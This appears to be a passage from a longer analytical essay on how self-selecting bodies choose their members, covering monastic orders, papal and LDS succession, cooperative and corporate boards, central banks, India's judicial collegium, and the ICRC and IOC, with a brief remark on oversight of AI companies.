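For centuries, monks had tried to reform religious life by founding new houses, some of which later grew rich themselves. Cluny was founded in 910 to restore Benedict's Rule, but by the time the Cistercians started in 1098, it was rich and its services were elaborate. The first Cistercians left the abbey of Molesme with their abbot, according to The Cistercians in Yorkshire. They grew wealthy too. Teresa of Ávila began her reform of the Carmelites in 1562 by opening a small new convent, and her followers later became a separate order.

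La Trappe in Normandy is a partial exception. Armand-Jean de Rancé received this Cistercian abbey as a boy, as a source of income. After a religious conversion, he set out to reform it in 1662 and became a monk himself. But he reformed the abbey largely by pensioning off the few remaining monks and bringing in stricter ones from elsewhere. The Trappists take their name from La Trappe. Its monks may leave in 2028, according to America's *Religious Life*.

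Voting explains much of this pattern. Reforming an old house means persuading a majority who joined under easier rules to accept stricter ones, while a new house attracts only people who want strict rules. Monks also lost little by leaving, because a new community mainly needed people and some land. Trustees who think their foundation has drifted can resign too, but the endowment stays with the colleagues they disagree with.

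### Popes and their electors

The pope appoints the cardinals, and when he dies or resigns, those under 80 elect the next one. He therefore chooses most of the people who will elect his successor. Pope Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 electors in the conclave of May 2025, well above the 89 votes needed, so they could have elected a pope on their own. On the second day the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, now Leo XIV, whom Francis had made a cardinal less than two years earlier.

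The conclaves of 2005 and 2013 suggest that appointing the electors gives a pope only limited influence over who succeeds him. John Paul II had appointed all but two of the electors who met in 2005. According to an anonymous cardinal's diary that an Italian journalist published, they still gave a large minority of their votes to Jorge Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis. He won in 2013, when every elector was an appointee of John Paul II or Benedict XVI, and he took the church in a noticeably different direction from both. Popes choose cardinals for many reasons, including geography and the importance of their dioceses. The ballot is also secret, so electors don't have to show loyalty to the pope who appointed them.

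Because of the secrecy, researchers must rely on leaks or indirect evidence. Before the 2025 vote, Giuseppe Soda, Alessandro Iorio and Leonardo Rizzo of Bocconi University mapped the cardinals' connections through shared Vatican posts and the bishops who had consecrated them. Prevost ranked first on one of their measures, status, which is based on links to other well-connected cardinals. A single election can't validate the method, but the result suggests that a pope can also influence the succession by giving people posts in which they meet many electors.

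The Church adopted the two-thirds rule for electing popes in 1179, after a series of disputed elections. The political scientists Josep Colomer and Iain McLean argued in 1998 that the rule made results more secure but caused long deadlocks. In 1996 John Paul II allowed the cardinals to switch to a simple majority after about 33 failed ballots. Under that change, a majority could refuse to compromise and wait for the threshold to fall. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007. No election had gone on long enough to use a simple majority, but the option could still have affected bargaining from the first ballot.

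### Succession by seniority

When the president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints dies, the apostle who has served longest takes over. The new president fills vacancies among the apostles with their approval. The succession rule grew out of the crisis that followed when a mob killed the founder, Joseph Smith, in 1844. Several men claimed to be his successor, and the movement split. Most members followed Brigham Young, the senior apostle.

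Someone still has to define seniority. In 1875 Young moved two apostles down the order because they had once left the group for a time, which put John Taylor next in line. Early presidents also took office after gaps of two or three years. Since 1898 the handover has normally taken days or weeks, and candidates have no reason to campaign.

The drawback is that presidents are often very old. Russell Nelson became president in 2018 at 93 and died in office at 101. His successor in October 2025, Dallin Oaks, was also 93. Ezra Taft Benson was too ill to lead for much of the last few years before his death in 1994, so his counsellors ran the church. Old leaders can still make major changes. Spencer Kimball was 83 when he opened the priesthood to Black men in 1978.

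Seniority also lets an appointment determine who leads the church decades later. Kimball made both Nelson and Oaks apostles in the spring of 1984, and they became president 34 and 41 years later. He could not know which of his appointees would outlive the others. The younger a new apostle is, the better his chance of becoming president, and nobody can later pass him over, even if the church's needs have changed.

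## What happens when there are elections but the board controls the candidates?

An elected board that decides who is on the ballot can choose its successors almost as freely as a board with no elections. The board of a cooperative or a listed company can often choose the only candidates its members or shareholders may vote for. A pope influences the succession by appointing the cardinals who will vote, which these boards can't do.

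The board usually appoints a nominating committee, which proposes exactly as many candidates as there are seats. If a director resigns mid-term, the board fills the seat, and its appointee can run in the next election as the incumbent. Members who don't attend the meeting may be able to let the board vote for them by proxy. Most members don't vote, because a single vote almost never changes the result and learning about the candidates takes time. Each rule has a sensible purpose, such as screening out unqualified people or keeping seats filled, but together they can leave members without a choice between candidates.

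### The iron law and the printers

The classic explanation comes from Robert Michels, the sociologist whose "iron law of oligarchy" O'Sullivan borrowed for his own law about institutions moving left. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels looked mainly at Germany's Social Democrats, because a party that preached equality seemed least likely to have a ruling clique, and he found that it had one. A party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time officials. They learn how the organisation works, run its newspapers and get better at public speaking, while ordinary members have their own jobs and are mostly glad that somebody else does the work. After some years the officials are hard to replace. They also depend on the party for their income, so they become wary of anything that might endanger the party, including revolution, which was the Social Democrats' official goal.

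*Union Democracy* (Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, 1956) describes the best-known exception. The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, had two lasting parties that competed for its offices, and sitting officers regularly lost. Members therefore heard criticism of the officers from people who knew the union well. Printers earned nearly as much as their officers, so an officer who lost an election gave up little income. Printers also worked odd hours, so they spent much of their free time with one another.

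These conditions are rare. Customers of a cooperative, for example, seldom know one another, and very few would spend an evening discussing its board. The three sociologists didn't think they had refuted Michels, but the printers showed that elections can remove the people in charge if an organised opposition can put up candidates.

### How much choice do members get?

Customers own America's rural electric cooperatives and elect their boards. In 2016 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local control of energy, reported that turnout was below 10% in more than 70% of them. At Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, one of the largest, the board for years appointed the committee that nominated its members, and incumbents had little risk of losing their seats. Members sued in 2007. Dozens of people ran in the first open election, in 2008, so the earlier lack of candidates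 was apparently not due to a lack of interest. In 2010 a jury convicted the former general manager of steering the cooperative's money to his brother and to a director's son.

American credit unions, which are banks owned by their depositors, have similar rules. Under the standard bylaws for federally chartered credit unions, the board's chair appoints the nominating committee, which must find at least one candidate per seat. Members can add a candidate by petition if 1% of them sign, though the number of signatures required is never below 20 or above 500. If nobody does, the chair can declare the committee's candidates elected without a ballot. But federal law forbids proxy voting, which removes one of the board's usual advantages.

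Nationwide, Britain's largest building society, belongs to its savers and borrowers. Its voting forms have offered a "quick vote" box that lets members back the board's recommendation on every item with one tick. A rival candidate needs nominations from 250 members. When turnout in such elections is low, a small organised group can decide the result, whether that group is the board, its critics or long-serving activists. Low turnout doesn't prove capture, though, since contented customers don't vote either.

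### The Co-operative Group

Activists controlled the Co-operative Group, a British business that runs food shops and funeral homes. It had about 8 million members in 2013, but they could vote only for 48 local committees. The roughly 600 people on those committees chose seven regional boards and 15 of the main board's directors. Independent cooperative societies filled another five seats. According to Myners (2014), *Report of the Independent Governance Review*, a new member needed at least five years to reach the main board, and a director also had to keep a seat at both lower levels.

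The group meant these rules to keep out "carpetbaggers", people who join a mutual to vote for turning it into a company and then collect a payout. The rules also excluded nearly everyone else. Myners counted only about 35 people eligible for the 15 regional directors' seats. In 2012 and 2013, three of the ten regional seats up for election had a single candidate. About 238,000 people voted for the local committees in 2013, which was 8.5% of those who received ballot papers and 3% of all members. Myners considered this comparable to turnout at Nationwide. The group had also agreed not to count service before 2009 toward the three-term limit.

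In 2013 the group's bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital. It had merged in 2009 with the Britannia building society, which held many bad property loans, and had then tried to buy hundreds of branches from Lloyds. The bank's chairman, Paul Flowers, was a Methodist minister with little banking experience who had risen through the elected committees. The bank's near-collapse also ended the planned Lloyds sale, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2014). The group lost £2.5 billion in 2013 and also lost majority control of the bank.

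Paul Myners, a former City minister, joined the board in December 2013 to review how it worked. He told the Treasury Committee that only he and the five directors from the independent societies had serious business experience. The rules allowed up to three outside professionals, but he was the only one the board had ever appointed. He found that regional directors earned up to £44,000 a year from their various posts in the group. He blamed the resistance to reform on a "culture of entitlement" among a small minority of members. Retail Week reported that he told the BBC insiders had captured the structure.

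Insularity is easier to show here than capture. The fees gave directors a reason to protect the system, but many of them also cared sincerely about fair trade and local charities. Myners thought this was part of the problem, because they pursued such aims without regard to the business. The elections can't explain everything, since regional directors had held a majority only since the merger that created the modern group in 2000–2001, and its decline had begun about fifty years earlier. Experienced directors don't guarantee success either, as several British banks with highly experienced boards failed in 2008. The strongest criticism of the board is the narrower one that its members couldn't question the managers' plans for acquisitions. Birchall (2014), a scholar of cooperatives who advised on the redesign, also put much of the blame on governance.

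Myners's remedy was to give more power to a nominating committee. He wanted a board of independent professionals and two executives. Every member would have a vote on them, but the committee would put forward only as many candidates as there were seats. He argued that an open contest can't guarantee the mix of skills a board needs, and that the best people wouldn't stand in one. A new members' council could name two of the five people on the committee. His plan would probably have produced a more competent board, but it would also have replaced one small group that controlled the candidates with another.

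In August 2014 the delegates approved a milder version with 83% of the vote (Co-operative Group, 2014). Most of those votes belonged to the regions whose boards the reform would abolish, which shows that an entrenched group can vote itself out of power, at least after a loss of £2.5 billion. The new board of eleven had three seats for directors nominated by members. City A.M.'s *Co-operative Group members vote for wide-ranging reforms* called the package "watered-down".

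In the first election for those three seats, in 2015, the members' council put forward six candidates, but a search committee allowed only three onto the ballot. The rejected candidates included Pauline Green, president of the International Co-operative Alliance, and the group's former secretary, according to a Guardian report preserved by News Sniffer. Green called the process flawed. Midcounties, the largest of the independent societies, threatened to seek an injunction, according to a Financial Times article carried by Euro2day. All three candidates won, but 35% of voters opposed the former Labour minister Hazel Blears, according to results from the Co-operative Group (2015). The board promised a new selection process and, if members approved the rule change, a fourth seat.

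 The Co-operative Group's *Could you be a Co-op Member Nominated Director?* confirms that the fourth seat now exists.

According to Retail Times, a joint committee chaired by the vice-president of the members' council has since vetted the applicants, and members choose from its shortlist. The council therefore has a say in nominations for four seats. For the others, members can accept or reject the board's candidates. All three of those candidates won between 89% and 95% of the vote at the annual meeting in May 2026, according to the Co-operative Group's *Co-op Member-Owners Make Their Voices Heard as Part of Today’s AGM* (2026). Such margins are normal when the board's candidates are unopposed, so they are little evidence of whether members would have preferred someone else.

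### REI's members reject the board's candidates

REI, an American cooperative that sells outdoor equipment, had three board seats to fill in 2025. Any member could apply, but the board's nominating committee chose the final candidates. It put forward two sitting directors, Liz Huebner and Michael McAfee, and one newcomer, Monica Schwartz. They had no opponents, so members could only vote for or against each candidate (Co-op News, *REI members reject all three board candidates in election*).

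Workers at 11 REI stores had voted to unionise since 2022 but still had no contract. Their union proposed two board candidates, Tefere Gebre and Shemona Moreno, and more than 10,000 members supported them, according to UFCW's *REI workers reject corporate backed candidates in historic board election* (2025). REI left both off the ballot. Moreno told Nonprofit Quarterly that REI claimed it never received her form, although she had screenshots of her submission. The union then campaigned for a "no" vote. Anger over REI's endorsement of Doug Burgum, President Trump's choice for interior secretary, may also have helped the "no" campaign, though REI's new chief executive had by then withdrawn the endorsement.

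In May 2025 REI (2025) announced that none of the three candidates had received enough votes. It gave no vote totals and had published none since 2019, when about 65,500 people voted. Nonprofit Quarterly's *REI co-op members back workers, reject board-imposed candidate slate* reported a union estimate of about 115,000 votes against the candidates. But REI Union's *Join Us In Our Fight to Hold REI Accountable* (2025) says 115,000 people submitted ballots, so the number who voted "no" was probably smaller. Even 115,000 voters would be less than 1% of REI's more than 20 million members.

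The board then appointed three other people to the empty seats, according to KNKX (2026). The union did win an acknowledgment from the chief executive that REI had to rebuild trust, and in August 2025 the two sides agreed on a national bargaining structure. As part of that deal, the union promised to stay out of the next board election.

REI held that election early, with voting from late December to the end of January. Members elected Rose Marcario, a former head of the clothing company Patagonia, and Chuck Sams, a former director of the National Park Service, and re-elected Ted Philip (REI, 2026). REI's critics might well have welcomed Marcario's and Sams's backgrounds. But the board had barely changed its stated criteria. It still looked for people who had run businesses of similar size, innovated in consumer industries and served well on other boards. By May 2026 bargaining had stalled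 again, and the union was calling for a boycott of REI's anniversary sale, according to REI (2026).

REI's board can reasonably set a minimum standard for candidates, since a retailer with sales of $3.6 billion needs directors who understand retailing, and the Co-operative Group had shown what can happen without them. But that doesn't justify offering only one qualified candidate for each seat.

### Why a free vote can have little effect

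In 1978 the political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled votes in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. The result depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose views lie on a line from 0 to 10, with the typical member at 3 and the board at 8. If the board fills the seat itself after a rejection, members who reject a candidate at 8 can expect another director at 8, so they gain nothing by voting "no". If a rejection instead led to an open contest that someone at 4 would win, members would reject anyone above 4. The board would then have to offer a candidate at 4 or closer to 3, even if no open contest ever took place.

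REI's rules resemble the first case. The model leaves out embarrassment, which seems to have mattered at REI. A board that has just lost a public vote may choose more acceptable people next time. But that pressure depends on someone organising another campaign, and REI's union had agreed not to organise one.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Managers can influence nominations too, even if the directors they help to choose are formally independent. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this as the share of a company's directors who joined the board after its chief executive took office, which they called "co-option". These directors count as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office and probably had some say in their appointment, even if there is no proof that he or she picked them.

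The sample covered the large, medium and small American companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010, with about 18,000 yearly observations. On average, 69% of directors counted as independent, but 47% had arrived after the chief executive. The share of independent directors stayed about the same during a chief executive's tenure, but newer independent directors gradually replaced those who had appointed the chief executive.

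Coles and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies. They also tested their results using a 2002 rule change, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new independent directors, who joined after the sitting chief executive.

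| Outcome | When co-option rises by about a third of the board | Test using the 2002 rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | About two-thirds weaker | Also weaker, but the evidence is borderline |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Also higher, with strong evidence |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, which could be chance | Stronger, which could be chance |
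| Investment in buildings and equipment | 3% higher | Also higher, but could be chance |

The ordinary comparisons can't establish cause, since a chief executive who does well may earn more and also stay long enough to see most of the board replaced. The rule change helps because the companies didn't choose its timing, but it clearly supports a causal effect only for pay. The reforms also reduced chief executives' role in nominations, so directors who joined as a result may have owed the chief executive less than earlier newcomers did. The test may partly measure the effect of directors being new, though Coles and colleagues found that inexperience didn't explain their main results.

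The measure of dismissal is also crude. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so the study counted every chief executive who left before 60 as dismissed. Some of them must have left willingly. The investment result disappeared when the researchers compared companies within the same industry instead of comparing each company with itself.

The most useful finding for oversight bodies is that independent directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office were associated with higher chief executive pay and a weaker link between company performance and the chief executive's dismissal. Independent directors who were already on the board were associated with lower pay and a stronger link. The usual test of independence, whether a director works for the company or has business ties to it, was a poor predictor of either outcome. An AI company whose managers help to choose its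 overseers could therefore pass that test and still have weak oversight.

Later studies mostly confirm that these boards protect chief executives, but differ on whether this is bad. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, linked them to more takeover defences, higher pay and poor financial performance. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* also found pay and dismissal less closely tied to performance, but it linked co-opted independent directors to more innovation. It attributes this to managers taking more risks on research when they won't lose their jobs over a failed project. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes support for both views.

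Both could be right, since a chief executive who is hard to dismiss is free to pursue good long-term projects as well as wasteful ones. But shareholders can at least see the company's profits and sell their shares. People who rely on an oversight body to guard a purpose usually have no comparable measure of its performance and no way to leave, so they have more to lose if the managers it oversees influence who sits on it.

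## What happens when central bankers, judges or international committees choose their colleagues?

Expert bodies that choose their own members tend to keep politicians out but also to recruit from a small circle. Governments that appoint such bodies often recruit just as narrowly, so changing who appoints members may not reduce insularity. Corruption seems to depend more on whether a member's vote is worth money to an outsider than on who appoints the member.

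### Who picks the people who set interest rates?

Very few committees that set interest rates choose their own members outright. Governments appoint most members, and self-selection occurs only in parts of the process.

The Bank of England before 1946 came closest to having central bankers choose their colleagues. Its Court of Directors set the Bank's interest rate, and on paper the shareholders elected the Court every year. Anyone who held at least £500 of Bank stock could vote, according to the Bank's account of its charter.

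In 1873 the journalist Walter Bagehot called the Bank of England's board "in fact self-electing", in a description reprinted in *The Court of directors of the Bank of England* (Walsh, Salib and Anson, 2026). When a director died or resigned, the others considered the promising young men at London's old merchant firms and picked one. They wanted young men because the governorship went by seniority, and a new director might wait twenty years for it. Bagehot admired the honesty of these choices, writing that "very few selections in the world are made with nearly equal purity."

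Honest selection didn't bring in a wide range of views. Thomson Hankey, governor of the Bank of England in the early 1850s, was still a director forty years later. In 1867 he attacked the idea, championed by Bagehot, that the Bank should keep enough cash to lend to other banks in a panic. The Bank had lent to them in the panic of 1866, and central banks now treat such lending as one of their main duties.

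Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England from 1920 to 1944, brought in some industrialists to balance the merchants. In 1941, with nationalisation looking likely, he told the chancellor that this might be the Bank's last free choice of directors. They agreed on the economist John Maynard Keynes, a critic of Norman's policies. The *Bank of England Act 1946* then removed every director on a single day and let the Crown appoint a new Court. But as Walsh and colleagues describe, the government went on choosing mostly merchant bankers and industrialists, plus a trade unionist. The historian Forrest Capie concluded that nationalisation had changed very little.

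In the United States, self-selection survives in the twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose presidents help set interest rates. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. Private banks in the region elect three Class A directors to represent the banks and three Class B directors to represent the public. The Board of Governors in Washington appoints three Class C directors, who also represent the public. The directors choose the Reserve Bank's president, subject to the Board's approval.

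Since 2010 the law has kept Class A directors out of that choice, because Reserve Banks supervise many of the banks these directors come from. When the New York Fed (2025) reappointed its president, it also excluded Class B directors with ties to certain kinds of financial institution. But bankers may still influence the choice indirectly. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General found that many Reserve Banks let Class A directors help select the Class C directors, who then vote on the president (*The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes for Selecting Certain Federal Reserve Bank Leaders*, 2026). The office warned that this could give the banks undue influence over who sits on a Reserve Bank's board, but it identified no case in which bankers had used the process to install a friendly president. The Board of Governors accepted all ten of the office's recommendations.

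Canada's government appoints the outside directors of the Bank of Canada, who appoint the governor for seven years with the cabinet's approval. The board may still side with the politicians against the governor. In 1961 the government wanted the governor, James Coyne, to leave, and most of the directors supported asking him to resign. He refused, so the government introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne then resigned.

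### Groupthink among economists

The best evidence of insularity in this field comes from institutions that don't choose their own members in the strict sense. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is supposed to warn countries about economic dangers, but it gave few clear warnings before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) blamed this partly on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to reason from one set of assumptions without challenging them. The staff were mostly macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline large banks and that a crisis was unlikely in a rich country.

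The evaluators also suspected "intellectual capture". IMF economists were sometimes in awe of the central banks they were supposed to assess, which had more data and many highly qualified economists. Several senior staff members said expressing strong contrary views could ruin a career. Some of the risks did appear in the IMF's report on financial stability, but almost half of the economists surveyed in its country departments seldom or never used it.

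Long service wasn't the problem. IMF staff moved between countries so often that they had trouble learning enough to challenge the local authorities. Economists elsewhere missed the crisis too, so the IMF's failure can't be entirely due to its hiring and culture. But its evaluators applied a fairly low standard, asking only whether the staff had identified the growing risks, not whether they had predicted the crisis.

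A similar complaint followed the inflation of the early 2020s. In 2021 the Bank of England expected above-target inflation to be temporary, but inflation reached 7% in March 2022 and 10.1% a year later. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) concluded that a lack of intellectual diversity had contributed to the forecasting error. Several witnesses pointed to the money supply, whose annual growth had risen from 4.8% in January 2020 to 13.4% by the end of that year. The Bank's monetary policy reports didn't discuss the money supply until August 2022. Andrew Bailey, the governor, replied that the Bank had considered it but thought households and companies were saving the extra money.

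The Bank's directors appoint only one of the nine people who set interest rates, the chief economist, so they could not have caused this by choosing their friends. The chancellor picks four outside members, and the Crown appoints the governor and three deputies on the advice of the prime minister and the chancellor. Tim Congdon, an economist who gave evidence, said that "friends are appointing each other". Three of the Bank's four deputy governors at the time had worked at the Treasury.

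The Lords' criticism of the Treasury is fair about independence, but it doesn't explain the mistake about inflation very well, because other central banks made the same mistake without the Treasury choosing their members. Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, gave the inquiry a better explanation. He said that economists learn the same models at university and take them into central banks, and that those models seldom include money or the financial sector. A different appointer would still have chosen mostly from people with this training, much as a growing group in the mathematical models moves towards the centre of its candidate pool.

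Studies of central bankers' votes give some support to the idea that background matters, though life experience may matter more than job title. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) found that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee who had lived through higher inflation tended to expect higher inflation and to vote for higher interest rates. This fits the journalist Martin Wolf's remark to the Lords that he suspected nobody at the Bank of England in 2020 had any experience of relatively high inflation.

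Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2009 that outside members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented more often than insiders, usually in favour of lower rates. But *A Decade of Dissent* (Harris, Levine and Spencer, 2011) found that members' careers had a negligible effect on how often they dissented. Dissent also shows only that members disagree, not that they make better decisions. For example, an outsider who habitually voted for lower rates would have made the committee's decisions worse in 2021, even while making it more diverse.

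### The fight over the Federal Reserve

Since 2025 President Trump has been trying to gain control of the Federal Reserve, the kind of danger self-selection is meant to guard against. He has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors in Washington, over mortgage fraud allegations that she denies. Her departure would have let him name someone more amenable, according to the Associated Press' *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026).

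In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a president can't fire a Federal Reserve governor without cause, and Governor Cook kept her seat while her case continued. On the same day the court let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will (Sherman (2026), *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). Jerome Powell also stayed on as a governor after Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, replaced him as chair (Williams (2026), *Who really controls the Fed board?*), which left Trump with one fewer seat to fill. In November the Democrats won the Senate, which must confirm new governors. They will probably block anyone they consider too close to the administration, according to Irwin (2026), *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*.

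The Reserve Banks make the committee harder to take over. Twelve people vote on interest rates: the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents in rotation. Trump's appointees held only three of the twelve votes in November 2026, according to an analysis by Nick Timiraos of the Wall Street Journal. In September, under a chair Trump had chosen, the committee had raised rates for the first time since 2023.

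But the Reserve Banks can't protect themselves from the Board of Governors. The Board approves the appointment of their presidents, and the law lets it remove them if it gives the cause in writing. A president of the United States with four allies among the seven governors could therefore also put pressure on the five Reserve Bank presidents who vote with them.

This seemed a real possibility in late 2025. Several Reserve Bank presidents had argued against cutting rates, and shortly afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that future presidents should have lived in their districts for at least three years, according to the Star Tribune's *Federal Reserve unanimously approves reappointment of regional bank presidents*. A week later, the Federal Reserve Board (2025) announced that its governors had unanimously agreed to reappoint the regional presidents. Their new terms run until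 early 2031.

Self-selection therefore helped protect the Federal Reserve, but the main protections were the limits on dismissal, Powell's decision to stay and the change in the Senate, which together kept Trump from gaining a majority of the governors. Critics can also fairly object that private banks help choose the people who have nearly half the votes on a decision that affects everyone.

### Judges who choose judges

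In India, judges took over the choice of judges. The constitution says that the president, who acts on the government's advice, appoints senior judges after consulting the chief justice. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that the judges' view must prevail. Since a further opinion in 1998, a collegium of the chief justice and the four next most senior judges has chosen new members of the Supreme Court. A smaller collegium of the chief justice and two colleagues decides on names that the regional High Courts propose for their own benches. The government can send a name back once, but must accept it if the collegium repeats it.

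India's judges had good reason to distrust the government. In 1973 Indira Gandhi's government passed over three senior judges for chief justice after they had ruled against it in a major constitutional case. In 1977 it passed over H. R. Khanna, the only judge to dissent when the court allowed detention without trial during the Emergency, a period of rule by decree. The government is also the country's biggest litigant, so if it picks the judges, it chooses who will decide thousands of its own cases.

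In 2014 Parliament tried to replace the collegium with a commission of three senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons" chosen by the prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition. Any two members could block a candidate. Hardly anyone in Parliament voted against the plan, and enough states ratified it.

In October 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the commission by four votes to one. The majority held that judges must have the decisive say in appointments, because judicial independence is part of the constitution's "basic structure", which even an amendment can't remove. The majority objected that the law minister and one other member, or the two eminent persons alone, could have blocked a candidate whom all three judges on the commission supported.

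The objection to the veto is reasonable, but it was a reason to change the voting rule, and the court struck down the whole commission. The judges were also ruling on their own power. J. S. Khehar, who presided, refused a request to step aside although he was in line to become chief justice. Jasti Chelameswar, who dissented, complained that even judges of the court couldn't see the collegium's records unless they became chief justice. The majority agreed that the collegium had faults and invited suggestions for improving it.

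Estimates of how much the collegium favours judges' relatives vary widely. Mathews Nedumpara, a lawyer who campaigned against it, claimed in 2015 that about a third of Supreme Court judges and half of High Court judges came from families with links to the senior judiciary. The Supreme Court's own figures, published in 2025, were much lower. Of the 221 people it had approved for the High Courts since November 2022, 14 (about 6%) were related to a sitting or retired judge. The two sets of figures cover different groups and periods, and Nedumpara was arguing a case. Even 6% is far above the share of judges' relatives in the population, though not necessarily above their share among successful lawyers, who make up most of the candidates.

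The evidence on social background is clearer. Government figures cover 715 High Court judges appointed between 2018 and early 2025.

| Group | Share of those appointed | Share of India's population (2011 census) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes (formerly "untouchable" castes) | 3.1% | 16.6% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 2.2% | 8.6% |

Women did somewhat better, receiving 34 of the 221 approvals since late 2022. But only eleven women had ever sat on the Supreme Court by the end of 2025.

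This pattern predates the collegium. George Gadbois studied every Supreme Court judge from 1950 to 1989, when the government had the larger say in appointments, and found that nearly all were men and most came from upper castes. In some cases the collegium has been more open than the government. It recommended Saurabh Kirpal, an openly gay lawyer, for the Delhi High Court in 2021 and repeated the recommendation in 2023, but the government didn't appoint him. A government can in effect veto a candidate by not acting on the recommendation, even when the rules give it no veto.

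Judges' control of appointments does not remove the government's influence over sitting judges. India's Supreme Court judges retire at 65, and many then take government jobs on tribunals and commissions. *Jobs for Justice(s)* (Aney, Dam and Ko, 2021) examined the court's cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014, when the collegium was in place. Judges were more likely to favour the government in important cases if they would retire long enough before an election for the same government to reward them. The court assigns cases largely without regard to retirement dates, so the comparison is fairly convincing. Founders who protect an oversight body's appointments may therefore also need to consider where its members hope to work next.

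### Two committees in Switzerland

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) are private associations under Swiss law that choose their own members. Neither needs an outside body's approval for its choices, unlike the trustees who oversee international accounting standards. Yet the IOC had one of the best-known bribery scandals of any self-perpetuating body, and the ICRC has had nothing comparable.

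Five citizens of Geneva founded the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 1863 to help wounded soldiers. Its governing assembly has 15 to 25 members, all of them Swiss. They serve four-year terms, and after three terms a member needs the votes of three-quarters of the assembly to stay. The ICRC's work depends on warring governments letting its staff visit prisoners and cross front lines. No warring government can put its representative on the assembly, because the assembly chooses its own members and all of them come from a neutral country.

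The International Committee of the Red Cross was insular for decades. All its members came from Geneva until the 1920s. Gustave Moynier was its president for 46 years, and his nephew Gustave Ador succeeded him in 1910. Most presidents in recent decades have been former Swiss diplomats.

This closeness to the Swiss state mattered in October 1942, when the committee considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war. The draft referred only indirectly to the deportation of Jews. According to the historian Jean-Claude Favez, who had access to the committee's archives, most members had favoured the appeal. But Philipp Etter, a committee member and Switzerland's president that year, came to the meeting and spoke against it, and the committee dropped it. Members also feared that Germany would stop them from helping prisoners of war, so capture by the Swiss government doesn't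 fully explain the decision. But a committee with no serving politician on it could have weighed that risk without also worrying about Switzerland's relations with Germany. The ICRC has since described its response to the Holocaust as a failure.

Pierre de Coubertin set up the IOC in 1894 and let its members choose new members, because he wanted them to represent the Olympic movement in their countries rather than serve as national delegates. This gave governments little formal power over the IOC, but members' votes became very valuable once cities began competing hard to host the Games.

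In 1995 the IOC gave the 2002 Winter Games to Salt Lake City. Three years later a local television station reported that the city's bid committee had been paying university costs for the daughter of an IOC member from Cameroon. Investigators then found that the committee had spent more than $1 million on IOC members and their families, including medical treatment, travel and cash payments. The IOC expelled six members in 1999, and four others resigned. A US court acquitted the two leaders of the bid in 2003. Self-selection meant that IOC members answered only to colleagues who had also been receiving gifts from bidding cities, though it hadn't directly caused the bribery.

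Sponsors threatened to leave, and a congressional committee questioned the IOC's president, Juan Antonio Samaranch. In December 1999 the IOC adopted 50 reforms. It banned members from visiting bidding cities, replaced service until 80 with renewable eight-year terms and an age limit of 70 for new members, and limited presidents to twelve years. It also reserved up to 45 of its 115 seats for active athletes and the leaders of sports federations and national Olympic committees. At the Games, athletes vote for some of their representatives, but the IOC's members still formally elect every new member.

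| | ICRC | IOC since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 to 25, all Swiss | Up to 115, from many countries |
| Length of term | Four years, with a higher threshold after three terms | Eight years, renewable |
| Main source of money | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | Broadcasting rights and sponsorship |
| Most valuable decision for an outsider | Few that benefit a particular bidder | Which city hosts the Games |
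| Who can apply pressure | Donors and warring governments | Sponsors, broadcasters and prosecutors |

The ICRC and the IOC handle similar amounts of money, so that doesn't explain the difference between them. The ICRC planned to spend about 1.8 billion Swiss francs in 2026, and the IOC's income averaged roughly $1.9 billion a year from 2021 to 2024. But an IOC member's vote could help a city win a contest worth billions to it, and ICRC members have no similar prize to give. Both organisations are private associations under Swiss law, so the law doesn't explain the difference either, though in the 1990s bribing a member of such an association was less likely to be a crime than bribing an official.

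Funding sources probably matter. Governments can cut their contributions if they lose confidence in the ICRC, and recent cuts have forced it to shed thousands of jobs. This dependence makes the ICRC careful, but it also gives a few large donors influence over a body that is supposed to be neutral. The IOC's sponsors cared mostly about its reputation, so they did little until the scandal became public. Two organisations are too few to separate the effects of funding from differences in size, purpose and press attention.

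Prosecutors in France and Brazil later investigated suspected vote-buying for the 2016 and 2020 Games, so the 1999 reforms may not have been enough. In 2019 the IOC went further by changing how it picks hosts. Its leaders now negotiate with interested cities and usually put one forward for members to approve, which is how Salt Lake City won the 2034 Winter Games. A bidder therefore gains much less from winning a single member's vote, but members have lost most of their choice, as voters do when a cooperative's board controls the ballot.

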